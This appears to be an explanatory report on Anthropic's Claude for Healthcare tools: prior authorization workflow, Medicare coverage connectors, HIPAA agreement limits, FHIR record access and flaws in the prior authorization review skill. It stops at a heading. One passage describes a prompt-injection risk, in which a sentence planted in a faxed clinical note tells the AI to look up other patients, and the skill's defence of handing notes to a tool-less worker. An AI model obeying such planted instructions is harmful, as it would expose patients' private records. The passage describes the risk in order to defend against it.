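# Claude for Healthcare: tools for prior authorization, claims appeals and patient message triage

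## What Anthropic released and the work it is meant to speed up

Claude for Healthcare, which Anthropic announced on 11 January 2026, is a set of database links and instruction files for its AI model, Claude. It serves US payers (the insurers and public programmes that pay for care) and providers (the clinicians and hospitals that give it). Payers and providers exchange a lot of paperwork about which treatments the payer will cover, and most of what Anthropic advertised to them concerns that paperwork.

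*Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) reports a talk that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, gave ten months later, in November. He said that models can help with administrative work now, but that AI would need better information, validation and safety testing before acting independently for a patient.

### One request, from order to appeal

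Suppose a surgeon orders a knee replacement for a patient on a Medicare Advantage plan, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. Before the hospital books the operation, someone in the surgeon's office checks whether the plan requires prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval of a treatment, test or drug before it will pay. If it does, the staff prepare a request that includes an ICD-10 code for the diagnosis and a CPT code for the operation. (CPT and a companion code set, HCPCS, cover billed services and supplies.) The request also includes the surgeon's ten-digit National Provider Identifier (NPI) and clinical evidence, such as office notes, X-rays and a record of the physical therapy that did not help.

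The payer reviews the packet through utilization management, in which it judges whether the plan covers the requested care and whether the care is medically necessary. A coverage policy defines medical necessity by specific criteria, which for a knee procedure might include X-ray evidence of joint damage and a failed course of gentler treatment. Medicare publishes its policies as National Coverage Determinations (NCDs) and, for single regions, Local Coverage Determinations (LCDs). Under a 2023 rule, Medicare Advantage plans must use traditional Medicare's coverage rules and may not substitute stricter ones, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the evidence for policymakers.

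A reviewer compares the packet with the criteria, then approves the request, denies it or pends it, meaning the plan asks for more information before deciding. Since 1 January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven days to decide standard ones. The surgeon may also get to argue the case with a clinician at the plan in a peer-to-peer review.

If the payer approves, the operation goes ahead, and the hospital and surgeon then send the payer their claims, or bills. The payer can still refuse a claim, for instance because the codes on the bill differ from the codes it approved. A denial can therefore be a refusal to approve care before treatment or a refusal to pay for it afterwards. In either case, an appeal asks the payer to reverse the decision, and the provider's staff usually have to go back to the record and show how the care meets each criterion.

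According to AcademyHealth, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied about 7.7 percent of requests. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of those. That works out to roughly 4.1 million denials, 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About nine in ten denials stood, nearly all because nobody appealed them.

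The 80.7 percent figure should not be applied to denials that nobody appealed. People with strong cases appeal more often, and some appeals succeed only because they include better documentation than the first request. A better estimate of wrongful denial comes from the inspector general of the US health department, whose office reported in 2022 that 13 percent of the denied requests in a random sample from Medicare Advantage met Medicare's coverage rules.

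### What the process costs and what it saves

The best-known figures on the burden of prior authorization come from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and campaigns against the way insurers now practice it. The AMA's 2025 survey covered 1,000 practicing physicians, and Medical Economics (2026) reported the results in May. On average, a physician completes 40 requests a week, which take the physician and staff a combined 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. Two in five physicians employ someone who works only on prior authorization.

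Of the physicians surveyed, 95 percent said that prior authorization delays necessary care, 79 percent that patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26 percent that it has led to a serious adverse event. These are percentages of physicians, and the survey does not report what share of requests ran late. AcademyHealth adds that physicians are not neutral when answering questions about a policy they oppose, and gives more weight to a study by Kyle and Keating, which used insurance claims instead of recollections. Kyle and Keating followed Medicare patients who were already stable on an oral cancer drug when their plan imposed a new authorization requirement. Compared with similar patients on other plans, their next refill came about ten days later, and the odds that they stopped filling the prescription within four months rose sevenfold.

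Payers also have a case for prior authorization. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, calls it "a vital patient safeguard", and there is good evidence that it saves money on the services it targets. The strongest study in AcademyHealth's review, by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, relied on Medicare's random assignment of low-income patients to default drug plans, which differ in the drugs they restrict. Restricting a drug made patients 26.8 percent less likely to fill a prescription for it. Across the plans, the restrictions saved about $96 per patient a year and cost about $10 in paperwork.

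Another study examined scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, a service with a long record of improper billing. Spending on those rides fell 77 percent after Medicare required prior authorization, and the researchers detected no harm on the health and access measures they tracked. Without such review, traditional Medicare's yearly spending on skin substitutes, a kind of wound dressing, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion by 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products, spent about 93 percent less on clinically similar patients.

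Both studies concern narrow targets with cheap alternatives, and neither justifies reviewing thousands of different services. The $10 figure also leaves out the physician's side of the transaction. Much of the quarrel arises because the insurer keeps the savings while practices and patients bear most of the cost. Insurers concede that the process needs repair. More than 50 of them signed a pledge in June 2025 to streamline it, and they have since reported an 11 percent cut in the volume of prior authorizations. But physicians surveyed by the AMA reported 39 requests a week in the survey before the pledge and 40 in the one after.

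An AI tool's effect depends partly on whether the payer or the doctor's office uses it. A tool that helps a payer's reviewer decide faster may shorten the patient's wait, but it doesn't directly reduce the 13 hours a week spent on prior authorization in the doctor's office. It could also make denials easier to issue, and six in ten physicians surveyed by the AMA worry that AI will increase denial rates.

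### Skills and connectors

The release has two kinds of component, connectors and agent skills. A connector lets Claude query an outside database or system. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* as an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting AI to external data sources. An agent skill is a folder of instructions and files that Claude reads when a task calls for it. The instructions are ordinary text, which a department manager could open and edit.

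Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains why Claude needs both connectors and skills. Claude can tell from the names and descriptions of a connector's tools what actions are available, but not how to handle a particular kind of case. A skill supplies that knowledge, and Claude loads it only when a task requires it, which saves space in the model's context.

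In the knee replacement example, a reviewer at the plan gives Claude the packet and asks for a review. Claude recognizes that the prior authorization skill applies and reads its instructions, which call for checking the surgeon, the diagnosis code and the Medicare policy. Claude makes each check through a different connector. It then follows the instructions to extract the clinical facts, set out the argument for medical necessity and confirm that the packet contains the required documents. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes these as initial checks for a human reviewer to verify.

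Without the connectors, Claude would have to rely on what it learned about Medicare policy in training, which may be out of date. If it had the connectors but not the skill, it could look everything up but would have no fixed procedure, so two reviewers who phrased their requests differently might get different reviews.

Since 24 November 2026, a public beta has let operators of MCP servers publish skills alongside their tools, so users don't have to install the skills separately. The beta opened to individual subscribers and Team plans but was not yet available on Enterprise, the plan that matters most to hospitals and insurers.

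### What shipped and what Anthropic only described

Anthropic timed the January announcement to the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. The week before, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health for consumers and OpenAI for Healthcare for institutions. In November, OpenAI added agents that operate healthcare software to its healthcare product (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

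Anthropic added three connectors for payers and providers. One gives Claude access to the Coverage Database of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, including its national and local coverage determinations. Another looks up ICD-10 codes, and the third searches the registry of National Provider Identifiers (NPIs). Anthropic also mentioned PubMed, an index of more than 35 million pieces of biomedical literature, in the announcement. The PubMed connector already existed, but organizations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, could now use Claude for Enterprise and reach PubMed through it.

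Anthropic also added two skills. One helps software developers work with FHIR, the current standard format for exchanging health records between computer systems, as Anthropic's *How to use the FHIR developer agent skill with Claude Code* makes clear. The other is the sample skill for prior authorization review, which is intended for payers. Under the heading "Value Proposition", its instruction file, Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, lists cutting a review from 30–60 minutes to under five, which is best read as a goal.

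The announcement then listed prior authorization review, claims appeals, care coordination and patient message triage as things Claude can do with these tools. It described them in much the same tone, which can mislead readers, because only prior authorization review came with a template for doing the work. For appeals, Anthropic wrote that Claude can pull together patient records, coverage policies and guidelines to build a stronger case. For messages, it wrote that Claude can sort through them and pick out what needs immediate attention. A capable model could plausibly do both, but a hospital that wanted them in January 2026 had to write its own instructions, connect its own records and run its own tests.

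TechTarget's *Claude for Healthcare launches* lists medical record summaries among the tasks that the platform supports, along with prior authorization and message triage. Anthropic, however, announced them as a consumer feature that lets US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans connect their health records and ask Claude to summarize their history. It did not announce a record-summary skill for clinicians.

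Anthropic does not seem to have filled these gaps since. In June 2026 its public repository of healthcare skills, Anthropic's *Healthcare Marketplace for Claude Code*, held three skills: the FHIR skill, the prior authorization skill (labelled "Demo") and one for drafting clinical trial protocols, which dates from the same January announcement. In the August catalogue of its training site, Anthropic (2026) offered a how-to guide for each of the three but none for an appeals or message-triage skill. In early December the product page, Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, still presented appeals and message triage as uses but named no template for either. Its description of message triage was longer than before, adding that Claude "drafts responses for routine questions" and routes the rest to experts.

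| Advertised use | What Anthropic supplied in January 2026 | What its public pages showed later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization review | A sample skill for payers, plus the connectors | The same sample skill |
| Claims appeals | A description; the connectors can supply policies and codes | A description, no named skill |
| Care coordination and message triage | A description | A longer description, no named skill |
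| Building new health software | The FHIR skill and Anthropic's developer platform | The same |

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said of the launch in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, "These are not new models or even new products." He called the release a coherent set of connectors for the Claude that customers already had. The same article mentions models "trained specifically for healthcare and life sciences tasks", which is hard to reconcile with his statement. The announcement supports Kauderer-Abrams, because the model it names is Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's latest general-purpose model at the time.

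Anthropic made the connectors and skills available to every paying subscriber, from individuals on the Pro plan to large enterprises. To install the prior authorization skill, a subscriber downloads a ZIP file, edits it to match the organization's policies and uploads it in Claude's settings. HIPAA requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles real patient data, and for that work Anthropic directs healthcare customers to Claude for Enterprise or its developer platform. Large companies have since signed on, including UnitedHealth Group's Optum. *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* (Pennic, 2026) reported in July that Optum plans to use Claude in its claims operations.

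## Connecting Claude to coverage rules, codes and patient records

To review a request, Claude needs the patient's record, the payer's coverage rules, the meaning of the codes and some facts about the provider. For Medicare, the federal government publishes nearly everything except the record, and Anthropic's connectors make the published information searchable. Most of the legal and technical problems arise from the patient's record, which is private.

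### Medicare's coverage policies

An AI consulting company, deepsense.ai, runs the CMS Coverage connector and explains it in a guide, *CMS Coverage Connector*.

Medicare's Coverage Database includes national coverage determinations (NCDs), local ones (LCDs) and billing articles. Medicare's regional contractors, private companies that process claims, write LCDs for their own territories where no NCD exists or where one leaves details open. They also publish the billing articles, and Claude finds the diagnosis codes that a policy covers mostly in these articles rather than in the LCDs. The connector can identify the contractor for a state, search all of these documents and look for recent changes. It can also check a list of drugs that Part B excludes because they are self-administered.

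*CMS Coverage*, a page in Anthropic's connector directory, lists a tool that fetches national coverage determinations (NCDs), but only search tools for local coverage determinations (LCDs) and billing articles. The guide from deepsense.ai also describes full retrieval only for national documents. A local search returns the document's number, title, contractor and effective date, and, for billing articles, the covered codes. If the criteria for a service are in an LCD, a reviewer will probably have to open it and paste in the text, or have Claude look for it through web search. Otherwise Claude may fill in the criteria from memory, which the connector was meant to prevent.

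The list of tools also seems to change. Anthropic's directory lists eight, the guide describes seven, and *Connectors Overview*, another page from deepsense.ai, lists fourteen. The guide describes a tool that tracks both national and local policy changes, while the directory lists only a national one. Anyone who builds a procedure on this connector should check which tools their copy of Claude shows.

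A larger limit is that the connector covers only Medicare Part B. Part B pays for physician visits, outpatient care, laboratory tests, medical equipment and drugs that a clinician injects or infuses. The guide excludes inpatient hospital care (Part A), Medicare Advantage plans (Part C), prescription drugs (Part D), Medicaid and private insurance.

That leaves out most working-age Americans, whose insurers write their own policies. Someone has to give Claude those policies as files, and do the same for each state's Medicaid plans. For drugs, the connector can do little more than refer Claude to other sources. For example, Claude can find that Part B excludes imatinib, an oral cancer drug, and that Part D covers it, but not what the patient's own drug plan requires before paying.

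Medicare Advantage is a partial exception. These plans have to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules, so an NCD or LCD does apply to the patient who needs a knee replacement. But the connector has no information about the plan itself, including whether it requires prior authorization for the operation and which forms to submit.

The mistake to watch for is applying a Medicare policy to a patient who isn't on Medicare. The connector will return a real, current policy that looks relevant even if the patient has a different insurer, and a review based on that policy would look well sourced.

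### Diagnosis codes

The ICD-10 connector covers diagnosis codes and the procedure codes that hospitals use for inpatients. Claude can look up a code, search by description ("type 2 diabetes kidney"), list everything in a category and check whether a code is valid for billing. Anthropic's *ICD-10 Codes* also lists tools for browsing the hierarchy and finding codes by body system.

The hierarchy matters because payers reject codes that are too general. E11 is the category for type 2 diabetes, and a claim that uses E11 alone will fail. E11.9 and E11.65 are both specific enough to bill. For a patient whose diabetes has damaged the kidneys, the choice might be between E11.21, for diabetic nephropathy, and E11.22, for diabetic chronic kidney disease. The connector can list these options, but choosing between them requires the patient's chart. A valid code doesn't show that the patient has the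 disease.

The ICD-10 connector reads from a database that deepsense.ai keeps on its own server, while the coverage connector queries a CMS service. In March 2026, *ICD-10 Codes Connector* said the database contained the 2026 code set. The federal code year starts each October, so a service in December 2026 falls under the 2027 codes. If deepsense.ai has not loaded the new set, Claude could reject a new code or accept a retired one. A user can quickly check this by asking Claude about a code that changed in October.

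None of the connectors looks up CPT codes. This is an awkward gap for prior authorization, because the CPT code identifies the operation the surgeon wants to perform.

### What an NPI match proves

The NPI Registry connector has three tools. One searches for providers by name, place or specialty. Another retrieves a provider's record from an NPI, including credentials, specialty, state license numbers, practice address and whether the number is active. The third validates an NPI, but it only checks the format and final digit and doesn't contact the registry, according to Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude*.

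The final digit of an NPI is a checksum. The calculation doubles every other one of the first nine digits, starting from the right. It then adds up the digits of the doubled numbers, the digits left alone, and 24, a constant that stands for a standard prefix. The tenth digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten.

Anthropic uses 1234567893 in a sample prompt. Doubling every other digit, starting with the 9, gives 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2, whose digits add up to 23. The others, 8, 6, 4 and 2, add up to 20. Adding the constant 24 makes 67, so the last digit must be 3, as it is here, to bring the total to 70. The test catches any single mistyped digit, but one in ten random ten-digit numbers would also pass, and passing doesn't show that the registry issued the number.

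A full lookup can also show that the number belongs to a provider who registered the name, specialty and address given in the request. But the provider supplied those details and may not have updated them after moving or changing specialty. The registry shows that an NPI is active and which license number the provider reported, but a payer has to ask the state board whether the license is still valid. Anthropic suggests asking Claude whether a provider is "actively licensed", which the registry data can't establish. The record also doesn't show whether the surgeon belongs to the patient's insurance network or ordered the operation.

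### Research papers

PubMed is useful when a coverage policy doesn't address a question or when someone disputes the policy. A typical record contains the citation and an abstract, which is the authors' summary in about a paragraph. The full paper is available from the publisher or in a free archive.

Coverage questions can depend on details that an abstract leaves out. Suppose a payer calls a treatment unproven for patients who have already had surgery on the same joint. An abstract might report that the treatment reduced pain on average, but a reader would need the methods section and tables to learn whether the trial admitted such patients, how many it had and how they fared. Claude can quickly find candidate papers from abstracts, but someone should check the full text before using a paper to support a decision or an appeal letter.

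### A lookup in California

The deepsense.ai guide gives the example of a California clinic that is preparing a prior authorization request for a PET scan and wants to know what Medicare requires. The steps below follow that example and add a search for local policies and a check of the patient's diagnosis code.

1. Claude searches the NCDs for PET scans. The search returns policy numbers, titles and effective dates.
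2. It fetches the NCD that fits and reads which uses Medicare covers and on what conditions.
3. It looks up California and gets the name and identifier of the regional contractor.
4. It searches that contractor's LCDs for anything that adds to the national policy. Where no NCD exists, as may happen with a genetic test, the LCD becomes the main source of criteria.
5. It searches the contractor's billing articles, which list the covered ICD-10 codes.
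6. It checks through the ICD-10 connector that the patient's code is specific enough to bill, then compares the code with the article's list.

After these steps, Claude can tell the clinic which uses Medicare covers, which diagnosis codes the contractor accepts and which documents to send. The order of the steps matters. If Claude skipped the third, it might cite an LCD from another region, whose conditions don't apply in California. The prior authorization skill sets its own order for such lookups.

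These steps need only a service, a state and a diagnosis code. They don't include the patient's name, birth date or record number, which is important because of where the queries go.

### Who receives the queries

The server addresses in Anthropic's repository show that deepsense.ai hosts the coverage, ICD-10 and NPI connectors. When Claude looks up a California LCD, the query therefore leaves Anthropic's systems and goes to another company. Users do not have to sign in to deepsense.ai or sign an agreement with it, and the coverage and ICD-10 connectors work as soon as someone enables them. The PubMed connector runs at a claude.com address.

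Claude writes the queries from whatever is in the conversation. A good query about the PET scan would contain only the name of the scan and the state, but Claude could also include the patient's age, history and initials, particularly in a tool that accepts free text. The servers don't need those details, so an organization can instruct Claude to send only codes, states and provider numbers, and read a sample of the queries to see whether it complies. If a hospital wants to send patient details to an outside server, it needs its own agreement with the company that runs the server, because Anthropic's agreement does not cover that server.

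### What "HIPAA-ready" covers

Anthropic uses the label "HIPAA-ready" for a version of its service that comes with a business associate agreement and settings meant to support compliance. Buying it doesn't make a hospital compliant. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* sorts features into those the agreement covers, those that are available but not covered, and those that are switched off. Anthropic tells customers to process patient data only through the covered features.

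Among the subscription plans, only Enterprise qualifies for the agreement. A small practice on a Team plan can install the prior authorization skill but can't get the agreement it needs to use the skill for real patients. On an Enterprise plan, the Primary Owner accepts the agreement by clicking through it in the settings. Anthropic won't amend the standard text in that process. Accepting the agreement resets some of the organization's settings, and the organization can't undo the change from those settings.

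Developers can also use patient data through the API, the interface through which their software calls Claude. They have to sign the agreement and then ask Anthropic to turn the service on. In November 2026, Anthropic listed the following coverage:

| Feature | Status under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Chat, and projects, web search and research in chat | Covered on HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans |
| File creation and code execution in chat | Covered, except for network access and outside websites |
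| Skills in Enterprise | Usable but not covered; off by default |
| Connectors in Enterprise | Usable, but data sent to third parties is not covered |
| Messages API, the basic way for software to send Claude text | Covered |
| Outside MCP servers through the API | Usable, but data sent to third parties is not covered |
| Skills, Files, Batch and code execution APIs | Not available on the HIPAA-ready API |

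Anthropic's agreement does not cover skills, including the prior authorization skill, or what the connectors send to deepsense.ai. This is the case even though Anthropic presented Claude for Healthcare as a set of tools for organizations that HIPAA regulates, and wrote in January that Claude could check criteria against patient records "in a HIPAA-ready manner". An administrator can switch skills on, but Anthropic then leaves the organization responsible for complying with the law.

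There are probably ways around this. A payer could paste a skill's instructions into a project in chat, which the agreement covers, and attach its policies there. A developer could put the same text in each message to the Messages API and have the payer's own software query the public Medicare databases, so that no outside server receives the case. With either approach, Claude would lose the ability to load the instructions only when a task needs them. Anthropic does not describe either one as a way to comply. A payer's lawyers would want to read the implementation guide, which Anthropic releases on request and treats as the authoritative list of covered features.

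The agreement covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cowork, its desktop agent, on a user's own computer if the Primary Owner applies a separate configuration. Anthropic offers this configuration only to organizations with an account team. Claude Code can also qualify without it if Anthropic retains none of the data. Even with the configuration, the agreement does not cover skills or connectors.

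Anthropic keeps data from certain powerful models, such as Claude Fable 5, for 30 days as part of its safety work. It calls these "Covered Models", a term unrelated to HIPAA coverage. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that a hospital can use them with patient data in HIPAA-ready chat or through the HIPAA-ready API, but only if it accepts the 30-day retention. A hospital whose policy forbids the vendor from keeping any data has to choose a different model.

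One of Anthropic's help pages lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered by the agreement, but another says the agreement does not apply to services bought through an outside cloud provider. Any hospital that buys Claude through such a provider should get a written answer on whether it is covered before it sends a patient record.

### How records reach Claude

The simplest route is for a reviewer to attach the request packet to a chat as PDFs and ask questions about it. This needs no integration work, and it suits prior authorization, where the provider has already chosen the relevant pages. Developers on the HIPAA-ready API can't use the separate service for storing files, so their software has to include the packet's contents in the message.

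Uploading records is tedious when staff have to gather the pages from the hospital's record system, and FHIR offers a more direct way. It divides a record into standard units called resources. For the knee patient, a Condition resource would hold the arthritis diagnosis, MedicationRequest resources would hold the painkillers, and Observation resources would hold the test results. Each resource uses a shared coding system, so software from different vendors can interpret it.

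The FHIR skill that Anthropic released in January is reference material for programmers and does not fetch any of this. Anthropic says it covers the structure of each resource, which fields are required or optional, the main coding systems and patterns for validating data. Anthropic's *fhir-developer-skill* also lists sign-in and permissions, error handling and the grouping of resources into bundles. With the skill, Claude Code can help a developer write a working interface with fewer mistakes. Scripps AI Enablement's *FHIR Developer* describes another use, in which Claude turns a clinician's text into coded resources. It also distinguishes the skill from tools that connect to a FHIR server.

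By 2 July 2026 Anthropic had added a skill, named "fhir", that connects to hospital records in systems from Epic, Oracle Health, MEDITECH and others. Anthropic's *Pulling clinical data from a FHIR server* describes a procedure that starts with a small server program on the user's computer. The clinician signs in to the hospital's system through a browser. Claude then searches for the patient, confirms the match and retrieves only what the question requires, such as conditions, medications or notes from a certain period.

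The notes are the most useful part of the record for prior authorization, because evidence that physical therapy failed, for example, is more likely to be in a physician's prose than in a coded field. FHIR delivers the notes as attached documents. If an attachment is a scan, the skill extracts the text on the user's machine and then deletes the temporary copy.

Notes are also a security risk, because a model may obey instructions it finds in a document. Someone could plant a sentence in a faxed letter telling the AI to look up other patients. Anthropic's skill therefore treats every note as untrusted. It passes the text to a separate worker that has no tools, so even if the worker followed a planted instruction, it could not open another record or send anything out. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on Claude following the procedure, which written instructions alone do not guarantee.

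By default, one sign-in gives Claude access to every patient record the clinician can open. A hospital can instead limit a session to a single patient, which seems better for reviewing one request.

The HIPAA problem is more serious here. Anthropic's agreement does not cover skills or local MCP servers in Claude Code or Cowork, and the new skill relies on a local MCP server. Anthropic tells customers to keep patient data out of features the agreement does not cover. This seems to mean that a hospital can try the skill on the public test servers, which hold sample data, but should not use it with its own patients' data without further advice.

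### The interfaces due in January 2027

Payers may soon give hospitals much of what the coverage connector lacks. A federal rule from January 2024 requires many payers to offer a Prior Authorization API that a provider's software can query directly, generally from 1 January 2027. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and insurers that sell plans on the federal insurance exchanges, but not employers' health plans (CMS, 2024). CMS still gave the 2027 date at the end of August 2026.

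The interface has to show which items and services the plan covers, identify the documents that it needs for approval, and carry both the request and the answer. An approval must include when it ends, and a denial must include a specific reason. CMS requires FHIR as the format and recommends three technical guides for the main steps:

- Coverage Requirements Discovery lets the provider's software ask whether an order needs authorization.
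- Documentation Templates and Rules tells it what evidence the payer wants.
- Prior Authorization Support carries the request to the payer and returns the decision.

Payers must also share claims and clinical data with a patient's in-network providers and, if the patient agrees, with the patient's next insurer. The prior authorization requirements do not cover drugs, but in April 2026 CMS proposed a rule on prior authorization for them.

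Providers have a mild incentive to use such an interface. Physicians complete 40 requests a week, but clinicians in one of Medicare's payment programs will only have to attest that they sent at least one through the interface during 2027, or claim an exemption.

Many payers will miss the date or only just make it. In *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, Heath (2026) reported in mid-November that few were prepared to turn on their interfaces and most were struggling to connect their IT systems and adapt their workflows. Days earlier, federal agencies had invited payers and providers to try out their systems in a virtual test environment (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization*).

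Some organizations started early. In August 2026 Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, announced that clinicians at Ochsner Health, Froedtert ThedaCare Health, Denver Health and Summit Health could now see whether an insurer requires authorization when they place an order. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health supplied the data, and sixteen more payers were testing. Epic uses the Coverage Requirements Discovery guide for this. Until now, health systems have kept their own lists of each insurer's requirements, and these lists go out of date. With a live answer, care can start at once when no approval is needed.

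This is a real but narrow improvement. The tool does not yet gather the evidence for medical necessity or submit the request (Axios, *Insurer reviews get an automation boost*, 2026), so the longest part of the work is unchanged. It also depends on insurers keeping their data current, which they have long struggled to do with provider directories. Ryan Bohochik, an Epic executive, conceded to Axios that accurate answers require insurers to do "the work on their side".

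CMS's *Additional Use Case* lists other companies that have pledged to automate the entire process, including the health-record vendors Oracle, MEDITECH and athenahealth and the payers Cigna, Humana and Elevance.

Where a plan offers the new interfaces, they would be a better source than the coverage connector for a hospital that uses Claude, because the answer comes from the patient's own insurer. None of Anthropic's four connectors queries them, so the hospital or its vendor would have to build the link. The January FHIR skill is well suited to that job. Checking whether an order needs authorization wouldn't require a language model. Claude would help more with the evidence, by finding the passages in a long chart that answer the payer's questions. Bohochik expects AI to take over that work eventually, with human reviewers seeing only the hardest cases.

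## Reviewing a prior authorization request step by step

Anthropic's prior authorization skill reviews a request in two stages. First, Claude checks the request, compares the clinical evidence with a coverage policy and recommends a decision. Then someone at the payer accepts or changes the recommendation, and Claude writes a letter to the provider.

Anthropic includes a sample case in which a doctor requests a lung biopsy, presumably to find out whether a nodule, or small growth, is cancer. The nodule is in the upper lobe of the patient's right lung and grew from 8 to 12 mm in six months. It had a maximum uptake value of 4.2 on a PET scan, which shows how much of a radioactive sugar a tissue absorbs.

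### The files and where they disagree

Anthropic publishes the skill in a repository called anthropics/healthcare, and several websites carry copies. The main file, SKILL.md, outlines the workflow and points Claude to a separate file for each stage, which Claude reads only when it reaches that stage. The rubric contains the rules for turning findings into a recommendation. A README explains the skill to its users.

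Anthropic's main file, which appears with the same text in two skill directories, conflicts with other files in the repository. According to the main file, an unverified provider or an invalid code leads to an automatic denial. In the README, Anthropic promises that Claude will by default recommend only approving or pending a request. The rubric and the stage-one instructions, *Subskill 1*, also call for pending in these cases. The summary in the main file may be left over from an earlier version.

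Claude should end up following the rubric, because the stage-one instructions require it to read the rubric before recommending anything. But it first reads the main file, which includes a sample message reporting an automatic denial when a provider lookup fails, so a reviewer might see a denial message for a case that Claude later pends. A payer that adapts the skill should correct the sample message. It probably can't rely on Anthropic to do so, since Vibe Index's *prior-auth-review-skill* lists the last update as 16 January 2026.

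Users can upload the skill on the Claude website or install it in Claude Code with two commands.

### Startup

Claude first checks for the CMS Coverage, ICD-10 and NPI connectors. If any are missing, it names them and stops. New users may run into this because the front page of Anthropic's repository lists the skill's requirements as "None".

Claude then asks for four PDFs: the request form, clinical notes, imaging reports and laboratory results. Other supporting documents are optional, and the sample case includes one, the results of pulmonary function tests, which measure how well the patient's lungs work. This list suits a lung biopsy, but a payer that reviews requests for things like wheelchairs or speech therapy would need to change it, because those requests may not involve a scan.

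Claude checks only that the files exist and that it can read them. Its instructions don't include a check that every document belongs to the same patient. If a clinic attaches someone else's CT report by mistake, Claude might notice the different name, but the reviewer should check the names too.

In the last startup step, Claude looks for an unfinished review from an earlier session, but the instructions have a flaw. Claude saves its assessment only at the end of stage one and labels it complete, yet at startup it offers to resume only assessments without that label. The skill allows a reviewer to stop between the two stages, but a reviewer who does so may get no offer to continue when they return.

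Every assessment also gets the same file name. A payer that runs many reviews in one folder has to rely on Claude to ask before it overwrites an earlier assessment. Giving each request its own folder would be safer.

### The request details

Stage one starts with Claude collecting the patient's name, member ID, date of birth and state, a description of the service, the procedure and diagnosis codes, and the ordering provider's NPI. Claude then combines the member ID with the date and time to make a request ID, so anyone who pastes the request ID into an email also discloses the patient's member ID.

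The list omits some things a payer needs to know. Claude doesn't ask whether the request is urgent, which determines how long a Medicare Advantage plan has to decide. It doesn't check that the patient is enrolled in the plan or that the plan requires authorization for the service. It also doesn't ask what kind of insurance the patient has, which causes problems when it looks for a coverage policy.

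Anthropic's main file calls the sample procedure a "CT-guided transbronchial lung biopsy". In a CT-guided biopsy, the doctor usually passes a needle through the chest wall, while in a transbronchial biopsy the doctor goes through the airways with a scope. The two normally have different CPT codes and risks, so a human reviewer would want to know which one the doctor plans before approving either.

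### Checking the provider, the diagnosis and the policy

Claude next runs three lookups at the same time, since none of them depends on the others.

In the sample case, Claude skips the provider lookup. The sample request has a made-up NPI, 1234567890. When that number appears with the sample member ID, Claude marks the provider as verified and fills in "Demo Provider, MD". The number would fail a real check because its last digit should be 3. The documentation for a software package on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, uses it as an example of an invalid NPI.

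Anthropic sensibly requires both sample numbers so that a real request can't trigger the demonstration mode by accident. But a payer that tries the skill only on the sample case won't test the provider lookup, so it should also try some real NPIs, including one that is no longer active.

If the lookup fails, Claude offers to take a corrected number, to continue and pend the request, or to stop. The cause will often be a typing mistake. The connector's provider search matches nicknames and partial names, according to *NPI Registry Connector*, a guide from deepsense.ai, so a reviewer can ask Claude to search for the doctor by name before pending the request.

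Claude checks that each ICD-10 diagnosis code is valid and retrieves its description. A mistyped code can still be valid, so the reviewer should also compare the description with the notes. For example, if the notes describe a single lung nodule (R91.1) and the description names a different condition, the code is wrong.

The third lookup searches Medicare's policies by service description and the patient's state. Claude asks for up to ten results and reports the policy it finds by number and title. Anthropic gives no rule for choosing among several results, so Claude may pick a policy on a related subject.

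This could easily happen in the sample case. *LCDs & Medical Policies* lists the local coverage determinations of CGS, one of Medicare's regional contractors. One of them, L39658, is on molecular tests that estimate cancer risk in lung nodules after a bronchoscopy. A search for "lung nodule" could well return it, and the title would look about right. But its criteria apply to a laboratory test and have no bearing on whether the patient should have a biopsy. The reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing procedure codes, since the only code CGS lists for L39658 is a laboratory code.

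The search may also find no policy, as the list from CGS has no entry under "biopsy" or "lung". Claude then warns the reviewer that Medicare may not typically cover the service. This warning is misleading because, as CGS explains, neither CMS nor its contractors write a policy for every item or service that Medicare covers. Where there is no policy, CGS refers providers to the Social Security Act, federal regulations and the Medicare Benefit Policy Manual.

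Claude instead offers to stop or to do a general review of medical necessity. In a general review, it has no written criteria and has to supply its own, though the finished report may look just like one based on a policy. A reviewer who chooses this option should find the relevant passage of the manual and give it to Claude.

### When the patient isn't on Medicare

Suppose the patient with the nodule has insurance through an employer. Claude never asked about this, so it would search Medicare's policies anyway and could recommend a decision under rules that don't apply.

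Anthropic knows about this problem. After each successful search, Claude displays a note that the policies come from Medicare and that a commercial or Medicare Advantage plan may have different ones. A similar warning appears at the top of the audit document. But Anthropic lists Medicare Advantage, commercial and Medicaid plans as the skill's intended users, so the warning applies in some form to all of them. Their reviewers will see it on every request for which Claude finds a policy and will probably soon stop reading it.

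A payer could fix this by adding the type of plan to the request details. For commercial and Medicaid members, Claude would then read the payer's own policy from a file instead of searching Medicare's policies. Until then, the reviewer should compare the policy number in each review with the patient's plan.

### Procedure codes

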